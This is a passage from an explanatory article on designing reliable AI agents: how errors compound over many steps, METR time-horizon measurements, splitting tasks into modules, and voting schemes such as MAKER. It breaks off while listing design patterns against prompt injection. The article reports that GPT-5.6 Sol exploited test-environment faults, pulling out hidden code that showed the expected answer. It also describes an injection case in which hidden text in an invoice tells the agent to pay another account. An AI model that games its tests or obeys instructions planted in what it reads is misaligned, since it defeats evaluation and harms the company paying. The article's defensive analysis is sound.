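# Architectural safeguards for AI agents: splitting work, checking between steps and limiting dependence on AI

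## What AI agents are and why long tasks fail

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal that a person has given it, repeatedly choosing actions and taking them through software tools. Agents write and test software, search company records and handle office paperwork. These tasks take many steps, and an early mistake can go unnoticed and spoil everything that follows. Architectural safeguards are meant to prevent this through the design of the system rather than the training of the model. They include how designers divide the work, where they test intermediate results, and how much the system depends on its AI component.

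### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing and then usually train it further to follow instructions. During a task, it can use only that training and the text it is given. The context window limits the amount of that text, and the instructions, the documents and the record of the task so far must all fit inside it.

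A model cannot look up an order or send an email on its own. To do either, it produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The harness also supplies the rest of the context and controls when the model stops. The evaluation organisation METR calls it a scaffold in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and always measures a model together with one.

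In a workflow, by contrast, ordinary code determines the order of the steps and calls a model only inside some of them. A model's error can produce a wrong result at one step of a workflow, but in an agent it can also change what the system does next.

In a hypothetical example, an agent processes supplier invoices in 20 steps, where a step is one unit of work whose output the next step uses. In steps 1 to 5, the agent opens an emailed invoice and copies out the supplier, the amounts and the bank details. In steps 6 to 12, it finds the purchase order and compares it with the invoice line by line. In steps 13 to 15, it decides whether to pay, query or refuse the invoice, and in steps 16 to 20 it schedules the payment, files the documents and writes to the supplier. If the supplier has two open orders for similar goods, the agent might pick the wrong one at step 6. Nothing crashes when it compares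 the invoice with the wrong order, and the differences are small enough to look like freight charges, so the payment goes out on time.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Let p be the probability that the agent gets one step right. If p is the same at every step, success at one step does not change the odds at the next, and nobody corrects errors, then the probability of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and 20 steps per invoice, the invented invoice agent would process about 36% of its invoices without a mistake (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At p = 0.99 the share is 82%, and at 0.999 it is 98%.

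*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give task length. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of one half, that is about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can manage about ten times longer.

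None of the assumptions holds exactly. Copying a date is easier than choosing between two similar orders, so the true success rate is a product of unequal probabilities, and one unreliable step can lower it sharply. Agents also notice some of their errors and go back. If a check led an agent to fix four out of five errors, the effective p would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. The question is how far off the simple formula is for real agents, and in which direction.

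### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of measurement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

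In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) of Oxford University noticed that a simple rule fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. The rule assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is pⁿ again, with n counted in minutes. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

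Under this rule, the task length that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the length it completes half the time. Ord tested this against the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, and found the difference within the noise. METR later published both lengths for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for all three models come from METR's first suite of tasks.

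| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (prediction) | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Single estimates are noisy, but a ratio of 0.09 is far below 0.32. The 80% column matters more for anyone who needs reliable work.

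In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. METR's data had been refitted with a more flexible curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every model. Ord concluded that short tasks are less safe than the half-life rule suggests, and that the task length a model completes 99% of the time is probably shorter. Nobody can tell how much shorter, because the flexible curve puts this length at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gives, and both fit the data about equally well.

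Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could produce the same numbers without the failure rate falling during any task, as Ord had already mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and that the failure rate is constant within each task. Overall success drops to 80% at about 7 minutes, mainly because the agent fails some of the hard tasks. By 49 minutes it fails nearly all the hard tasks and still completes nearly all the easy ones, so overall success is about 50%. The ratio of the two times is about 0.15, less than half of what a single constant rate for all tasks predicts.

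METR's own data show this kind of unevenness. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's type of curve is right and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a suitable mix of task difficulties could produce the curve whether the failure rate within each task rises, stays level or falls (if not too steeply). Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is well below a quarter of its 50% horizon.

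Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the probability that two runs both succeed would be the square of the probability that one does. If each task were either always or never solved, the second run would always match the first. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets, against about 60% expected for independent runs. From such agreement, Zhao found no model for which the data establish a falling failure rate within tasks. The estimates suggest a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its estimates rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Zhao declares that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote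 the code. The paper gives firmer support for its negative result, that the horizon curve alone does not show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

The difference affects how errors should be handled. If the hypothetical invoice agent makes mistakes at random, running the same invoice again will probably give the right answer. If it fails on particular invoices, such as those from suppliers with several open orders, a second run will fail in the same way, and those invoices should be sent elsewhere.

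### Execution with the plan supplied

To see what happens inside a task, experimenters have to hold the difficulty fixed and vary only the length. Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. They gave the model a dictionary in its context, pairing common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan, because the words it receives determine each step.

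The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which answered directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge.

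The accuracy of single turns also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption that p is constant. The cause might be the length of the context or its contents. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history to include a chosen share of wrong answers in the model's own format, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. They call this effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, self-conditioning. Models of more than 200 billion parameters handled a correct history of 100 turns almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained errors.

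Qwen3 models that write out a chain of reasoning before each answer ("thinking" models) were equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors their history contained. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: training rewards these models for correct results over likely continuations, and the harness removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. For models without such reasoning, removing earlier history from the context reduced the effect of past errors. Asking these models to verify their own answers did not completely remove the effect, and majority voting over parallel attempts helped only slightly.

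Reasoning before answering also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most additions a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that had to answer without reasoning first failed beyond about six.

The tests used 2025 models, and adding numbers differs from office work. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and they count any slip as a failure even where an agent could have corrected it. They also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent tests, including simulated web shopping. For a designer, the most useful finding may be that what a step inherits from earlier steps affects how well it goes, because the harness controls what it inherits. The invented invoice agent is worse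 placed to handle the payment steps if it carries the full record of a muddled comparison into them than if it receives only the agreed result.

### Longer horizons, harder to measure

Models have improved a great deal since those experiments. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

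A newer update dates from 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

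A 16-hour horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, and a company would not accept a payment system that fails that often. If agents fail at a constant rate, as Ord originally proposed, a model with this horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and his later analysis suggests the limit is even shorter. The test tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from company data that agents at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

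By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task. Processing a thousand invoices is therefore a short task repeated. What matters for such work is the rate of rare failures, which time horizons measure least well.

### The advice of six cyber agencies

Security authorities have also encountered this problem. On 1 May 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States released joint guidance on agents with the national cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers the whole life of a system from design to operation. On this problem, it focuses mainly on interactions between components.

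In one scenario, separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out actions are tightly coupled, without strong validation between them. A small coordination flaw makes them repeatedly replan and hand each other vague subtasks until computing resources run short. Some parts then fail and produce false output, which agents further down the line accept as true. While the system is weakened, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. These instructions spread because the agents accept each other's messages without strong checks, and the final damage is far out of proportion to the original flaw.

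In another scenario, much like the invented invoice agent, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool gains all of that access, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs look legitimate.

These examples are illustrations, not incident reports, and the agencies give no figures for how often such events happen or how much their recommendations help. They recommend separate agents for separate functions with strict controls at each handoff, human approval before actions where a mistake would be serious, and a way to return to a known good state. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether a simpler solution would do or whether they need the process at all.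 Taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks would let the invented agent prepare a payment but not release it. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Three groups of design measures address these failures. The first divides the work into small parts with defined interfaces. This limits what each step inherits from earlier ones and what it can access, so that a muddled history or a compromised tool affects only one part of the system. The second adds checks between steps to catch errors that would otherwise pass unnoticed to later steps, such as the wrong order at step 6, before the company pays. The third ensures that the company can replace the AI component or work without it, because invoices still fall due when a supplier changes or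 withdraws the model, or when the company stops trusting it.

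## Splitting a task into small steps with fixed interfaces

A designer who splits a task has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Programmers faced this choice with ordinary software long before language models existed, and the classic paper on the subject advises against the obvious method, which is to draw a flowchart and make each box a separate part.

### Choosing the boundaries

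*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (David Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The first design has one module for each processing step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) and a fifth that runs them in turn. In the second design, each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others can get a character only by calling that module with the character's position.

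Both designs work, and Parnas points out that they could even produce identical running programs, but they differ in how easily they can be changed. If the programmers have packed four characters into each unit of memory and want to stop doing so, they have to change every module in the first design, because the modules share the packed table, but only the module that stores the lines in the second. Parnas concluded that designers should begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and build a module around each one.

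He also found a mistake in his second design. The specification for its shifting module required the lines to be delivered in a particular order. The rest of the program did not need that order, and requiring it ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

Designers of AI agents have a reason to divide a system by steps that Parnas did not have. Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones. If each step is a separate model call, the harness can pass only the result to the next step. This need not conflict with Parnas's advice, which concerned what programmers must know to change a system, not what a model receives while the system runs. A designer can hide each changeable decision in one module and still make a fresh model call for every step inside it.

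### What an interface contract contains

The interface contract of an ordinary software module specifies the inputs it accepts, the outputs it returns and the errors it reports. When the module contains a language model, the designer also has to decide what information the model can access and what actions it may take.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, wrote such contracts for working out the value added tax on a sale, often between two countries, which is a task close to invoice processing. The system has five subtasks: classifying the goods or services, determining which country's rules apply, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the buyer has to account for the tax instead of the seller. Each subtask returns a structured record containing the decision, the supporting details and the rule behind it. Ordinary code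 checks that the record is complete and that the decision fits the rule. If a record fails this check, or the model takes too long, the orchestrator repeats the subtask up to a fixed number of times. If it still fails, the orchestrator marks the case with the type of failure.

The most finely divided version of the system has five workers, each handling one subtask. The classification worker receives only the item descriptions and can use only a classification reference. The rate worker receives the country and the classification, and can only look up rates. The last worker receives the invoice lines and all the earlier records, because it has to calculate the tax. Santos counts two workers as different only if they differ in role, tools, the information they receive or how they exchange results, so a different prompt alone is not enough.

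Some handoffs can be much narrower. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a simulated household in which one agent may only move around and look at things, and a second agent then handles them. The first agent passes on only the name and location of each object, such as an egg on a countertop. In a simulated web shop, the handoff has to include candidate products, prices and options, because the second agent still has to choose among them.

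A contract can also make mistakes harder to make. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) describes a coding agent whose tools accepted file locations relative to the current folder. The agent gave wrong locations after it moved out of its starting folder. The developers changed the tools to require full locations, and the model then used them without mistakes. For the hypothetical invoice agent, a supplier number from the company's list would similarly be safer than a name, which two suppliers might share.

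Santos also tested where the boundaries should go by varying the number of workers while keeping the subtasks, tools and model fixed. Over 40 synthetic cases, each run five times, one worker produced the right answer in 72% of runs, two or three workers in 83% and five workers in 77%. With one worker, 23 of the 56 failed runs first went wrong at the choice of country. With two workers, none did. Some errors now appeared at the rate lookup, but the total number of failed runs fell to 34. With five workers, 39 of the 46 failed runs first went wrong at the last subtask, where a worker with a narrow job had to combine the other workers' records.

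None of the four planned comparisons in this small pilot remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Still, the pattern of errors suggests, as a rule of thumb, splitting a task where later steps need only the result of a decision and keeping together the steps that require weighing several results at once.

### Deciding which module runs next

Many of the terms now used for connecting modules come from Anthropic's guide. Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns*, a developer documentation page, lists the guide's patterns with sample code.

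In a fixed chain, ordinary code calls the modules in a set order, and each works on the output of the one before. The code can test intermediate results at points Anthropic calls gates. A chain suits a task that always splits into the same subtasks. It is slower, but each model call is easier. With routing, a model or a conventional classifier first identifies the type of input and sends it to a chain built for that type. This works only if the classification is accurate. Modules can also run in parallel, either because their subtasks are independent or to produce several answers to the same question, which the system then puts to a vote.

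An orchestrator with subagents is more flexible. A model breaks down the task after seeing it, assigns the pieces to other model calls and combines the results. The guide recommends this when nobody can predict the subtasks, as in programming, where the number of files to change depends on the request. Anthropic classes it as a workflow, but it has the main property of an agent because a model chooses the steps. The orchestrator can also be ordinary code. Santos wrote his that way because the order of the five tax subtasks was already known.

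*MadAgents* (2026) describes a research system for working with the physics software MadGraph, in which a model acts as orchestrator. The orchestrator instructs one agent at a time and receives its report. For longer jobs, it gets a list of steps from a planner and works through them one by one, while the workers see only part of the context.

Anthropic's commercial research system also has an orchestrator and subagents. According to Santos, the company reported in 2025 that the system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal research benchmark, but required much more model use. This design suits research because the results of early searches often determine which searches to run next. However, the company built both the system and the test, and a gain in open-ended research is weak evidence that the system would do better on routine office tasks.

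For such tasks, the simpler forms have a safety advantage. A routing error can send an invoice down the wrong chain, but a model that acts as orchestrator can skip the comparison with the purchase order or invent a new step. In its guide, Anthropic advises starting with the simplest arrangement and adding complexity only when it measurably improves the results. It considers a single model call with relevant documents and examples sufficient for many applications.

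### The invoice agent in modules

The hypothetical invoice agent could be split into a fixed chain of six modules. A router in front of them would send bills that never have a purchase order, such as electricity bills, to a separate chain.

| Module (steps) | Receives | Returns | Named errors | May use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (1–5) | Email and attachment | Supplier number, invoice lines, total, bank details | Unreadable file; missing field | This email; supplier list |
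| Order finder (6) | Supplier number, invoice lines | One purchase order | No open order; several possible orders | Order search, read only |
| Comparer (7–12) | Invoice lines, order lines | List of differences | Different currencies or units | Nothing |
| Decider (13–15) | Differences, payment rules | Pay, query or refuse, with the rule applied | No rule fits | Nothing |
| Payer (16–17) | Decision, supplier number, amount | Payment reference | Payment already exists; bank refuses | Payment scheduling |
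| Correspondent (18–20) | Decision, documents, payment reference | Filed documents, letter to supplier | No contact address | Filing; email to this supplier |

In the earlier example, the agent picked the wrong one of two open orders at step 6, and nothing stopped it. In this design, the order finder can also answer "several possible orders", which sends the invoice to a person. A model might still pick an order without noticing the ambiguity, so it is safer for the module's code to count the supplier's open orders and return that answer itself when there is more than one.

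The modules follow the order of the work, but each also contains something likely to change. New invoice formats affect only the reader. If the company decides to accept larger freight charges, it changes the rules in the decider. Both the order finder and the correspondent use the purchasing system, so one shared piece of code should hide how that system works, as Parnas would advise.

### One move per call

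These modules still contain up to six steps each, and a designer could split them further. The most extreme published example is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

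Models do badly when they have to solve the whole Tower of Hanoi puzzle in one go. *Lost in Context* (2026) gives results for five models released in 2025. With five disks, which take 31 moves, every model succeeded in at least 93% of attempts. The highest success rate fell to 16% with ten disks and 2% with twelve.

In MAKER, each model call makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position in an exact format, and code passes both to the next call, which receives no other history. Meyerson and colleagues speak of microagents, but MAKER is a workflow because ordinary code runs the loop.

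### Voting until one answer leads

To correct errors, MAKER calls the model several times for each move and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. Let p be the probability that a single call gives the right answer. In the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same answer, so the vote is between only two answers.

Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever the length of the sequence. The right answer therefore wins with probability

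1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote. If the votes are independent and p is the same throughout, the probability of this is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For the 20-disk puzzle, s is about 1.05 million. With p = 0.99, a lead of two votes would almost never produce a perfect solution. A lead of three would give a 34% chance of one, and a lead of four would give 99%. Even with p = 0.9, a lead of eight would give 98%.

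The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To complete the task with probability t, MAKER needs

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up to a whole number. At p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead allows a task about 99 times as long for the same chance of success. For a 95% chance, a task of a million steps needs k = 4, and a task a million times longer needs only k = 7. The average number of votes per step is close to k/(2p − 1), so a lead of four takes just over four votes at this accuracy.

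By the same arithmetic, if the hypothetical invoice agent voted at every step with p = 0.95, its share of faultless invoices would rise from 36% to about 95% with k = 2 and 99.7% with k = 3. This assumes that the errors are random and that the system can compare the answers.

Voting becomes expensive when each call makes many moves. Two answers agree only if all their moves match, and a call that makes m moves gets all of them right with probability pᵐ. If c is the price of one move, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

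c·s·k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)),

which rises exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, the factor 1/pᵐ⁻¹ is about 1.1 for ten moves per call, 2.7 for a hundred and 23,000 for a thousand. The required k falls a little as m grows, but not nearly enough to compensate. Almost every thousand-move answer would contain some mistake, and most of these answers would match no other.

These numbers are strong evidence against very long calls but only weak evidence against short groups of moves. In the formula, a ten-move call costs ten times as much as a one-move call, but the system would send the rules and the strategy only once for all ten moves. So ten moves per call might cost less in practice, if p stayed the same within the call.

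### Discarding suspicious answers

Meyerson and colleagues noticed in early tests that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write at length and break the required format. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format, and requests a new one instead of trying to repair it. The format rules include one simple test of content, that the new position contains each of the 20 disks exactly once.

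In the longest answer from the first round of voting, for example, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it, so it counted three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy. It kept reconsidering the same moves until it reached the 2,048-token output limit. The shortest answer in that round took 256 tokens.

Discarding answers raises the cost because the system has to replace them. If a fraction v of answers survives, the cost rises by a factor of 1/v. But the remaining answers should be more accurate, and k can sometimes be smaller.

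### The million-step run

Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues estimated p for several models on a random sample of steps. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Relatively small models without a separate reasoning phase performed about as well as more advanced reasoning models. The researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The open model gpt-oss-20B had a lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

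MAKER used a k of 3, the smallest lead that gave a projected success rate of at least 95%. About one in a thousand answers of normal length was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. In the run itself, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This was only one run of the full puzzle, but it required more than a million correct votes.

Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each further round. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The published examples for this step include two different wrong answers, in which the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and put disk 13 onto disk 2. Both passed the format rules. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected the illegal move, but the researchers wanted to test what the models could do themselves.

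Meyerson and colleagues also examined how much discarding suspicious answers had helped. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, but such answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding had a clearer effect on shared errors, which are mistakes that several models, or repeated runs of one model, make on the same input. To measure these, they counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. They expected no more than one or two such steps if errors were independent, but found many more when they allowed long answers, especially if code repaired the badly formatted ones. Discarding removed only some of these double errors.

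### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and finding these can be the hard part of a task. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how much a plan helps with mathematics problems. On a small held-out set of 32 problem families, a model solved 13 without help and 20 with a correct outline of the steps. It solved 12 with a random outline and 13 with a generic one, so the benefit came from having the right steps. Also giving it the answers to the intermediate steps did not raise the total above 20.

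In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let a version of MAKER divide the work itself. Some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, some chose among the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% success. Multiplication, however, has well-known rules for dividing it up.

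The puzzle also has a small and fully known state. Each call receives the position of every disk, and nothing outside the prompt can affect the right move. Handling an invoice correctly, however, may depend on a telephone call last week in which the supplier agreed to a discount. If the records don't mention the discount, splitting the task into fifty model calls won't supply the missing information.

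MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. This works for a disk position, a supplier number or a choice between paying and refusing, but two acceptable letters to a supplier will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide whether such answers are equivalent, but that model could make mistakes.

Above all, the right answer must be the most likely one. Suppose a model chooses the right order 40% of the time and the same wrong order 60% of the time. If an order needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

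### When a few steps are hard

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, later found the same problem on another puzzle. They compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty square between them. The pieces slide or jump forward until the two colours have swapped places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model again received the best strategy in its prompt.

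Making one move per call generally worked better than letting the model make as many moves as it could before starting again from the new position. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the harder versions. Adding voting, using MAKER's rule with k = 3, helped up to a point, as these results for OpenAI's o4-mini show.

| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
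| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

A method that can handle a million moves in one puzzle thus failed on another that needs fewer than 200. The difference lies in how the errors were distributed, because more votes do not help when the model keeps making the same mistake. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but from n = 12 onwards the model was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Typically it miscounted a long row of identical red pieces and returned a board one square too short.

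MAKER discards suspicious answers, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this step and consider it unclear how well it would catch such errors. A rule that the board must keep its length would catch the errors just described, but the system would still need to get a correct answer. As another remedy, they suggest giving each piece its own number, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, but they did not test this. Numbering the pieces would change the interface and would not require a better model.

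Their own method, LEAD, makes the steps overlap. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the position before it. LEAD keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made, then votes on the next move they imply. Starting from an earlier position can help because a model may get a hard move right when it reaches it from an easier one, even if it gets that move wrong when it starts there. At n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. It can still fail if all the first calls agree on a wrong move, and for the longest puzzles the researchers had to increase the number of first calls to 70.

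Small steps with voting have also worked in a longer calculation. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one model directs the 196 operations of MD5, a standard procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint. Three separate model calls, each starting with an empty context, compute each operation, and the majority answer returns to the directing model. These calls got most operations right, and together the models could compute the fingerprint without an exact calculator. But as in both puzzles, the whole procedure was known in advance.

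For the hypothetical invoice agent, these experiments support voting on some steps much more than on others. Copying an amount from a clear scan has one correct answer, and if the model usually reads the amount correctly, that answer will probably win the vote. Comparing two columns of figures needs no vote because ordinary code can do it. Choosing between two similar open orders is more like the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, so those invoices should still go to a person.

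## Separating the parts that read untrusted text from the parts that act

Most of the errors discussed so far were accidents, but an agent that reads documents from outside the company can also encounter text that somebody wrote to mislead it. Suppose the invoice agent opens an emailed invoice containing a line in tiny white type that tells the model to pay a different account. The harness puts the company's instructions and the invoice into the same context window, and the model may follow instructions from both. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the model mistakes text in the data it reads for instructions. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a form become part of a database command.

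Running a model several times and taking a vote offers little protection against instructions hidden in untrusted text, because the model reads the same instructions each time. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or use filters to remove them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, regard these defences as useful heuristics that make attacks harder without ruling them out. The researchers instead look for designs that stay safe even when an attack on the model succeeds.

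### Three properties that are dangerous together

How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session, which begins with a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable form of validation has to supervise it.

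If built as a single agent, the hypothetical invoice agent has all three properties. The company could restrict it to messages from trusted senders, but a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. The agent could not do its job without access to the company's records. The remaining option is to let it only prepare payments and letters, which a person then releases.

Splitting the agent into modules lets the designer give each module different permissions. In the six-module design described earlier, the reader sees the untrusted email but cannot pay anyone, and the payer can schedule payments but never sees the email. This follows the older security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions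 are authorised. The payer's login, for example, should not also let it add new payees. Designers can also limit what a module reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a booking assistant should see the free times in a calendar but not the event descriptions, where other people's text may appear.

Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and reports no tests of it. Counting each module's properties separately can also be misleading. If the reader returned a free-text summary and the payer were a model that read it, the summary could contain the hidden line. The combined system would then have all three properties, even though each module had only two.

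The six-module design still has a gap of this kind. Item descriptions are free text that passes from the reader to the comparer, whose list of differences goes to the decider. An instruction hidden in a description could therefore influence the decision to pay. Ordinary code could close this path by making the comparison and reporting only line numbers and amounts. The correspondent also receives the supplier's documents and can send email, so it would be safer for code to file the documents and fill in a standard letter.

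### Six patterns for the boundary

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each pattern achieves this by restricting which tasks the agent can do.

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model receives the user's request and chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order. Ordinary code carries out the action, and none of the results go back to the model. Text in the company's data therefore cannot influence the model. The model cannot read those results either, so it could start a report on unpaid invoices but could not copy an amount from an invoice.

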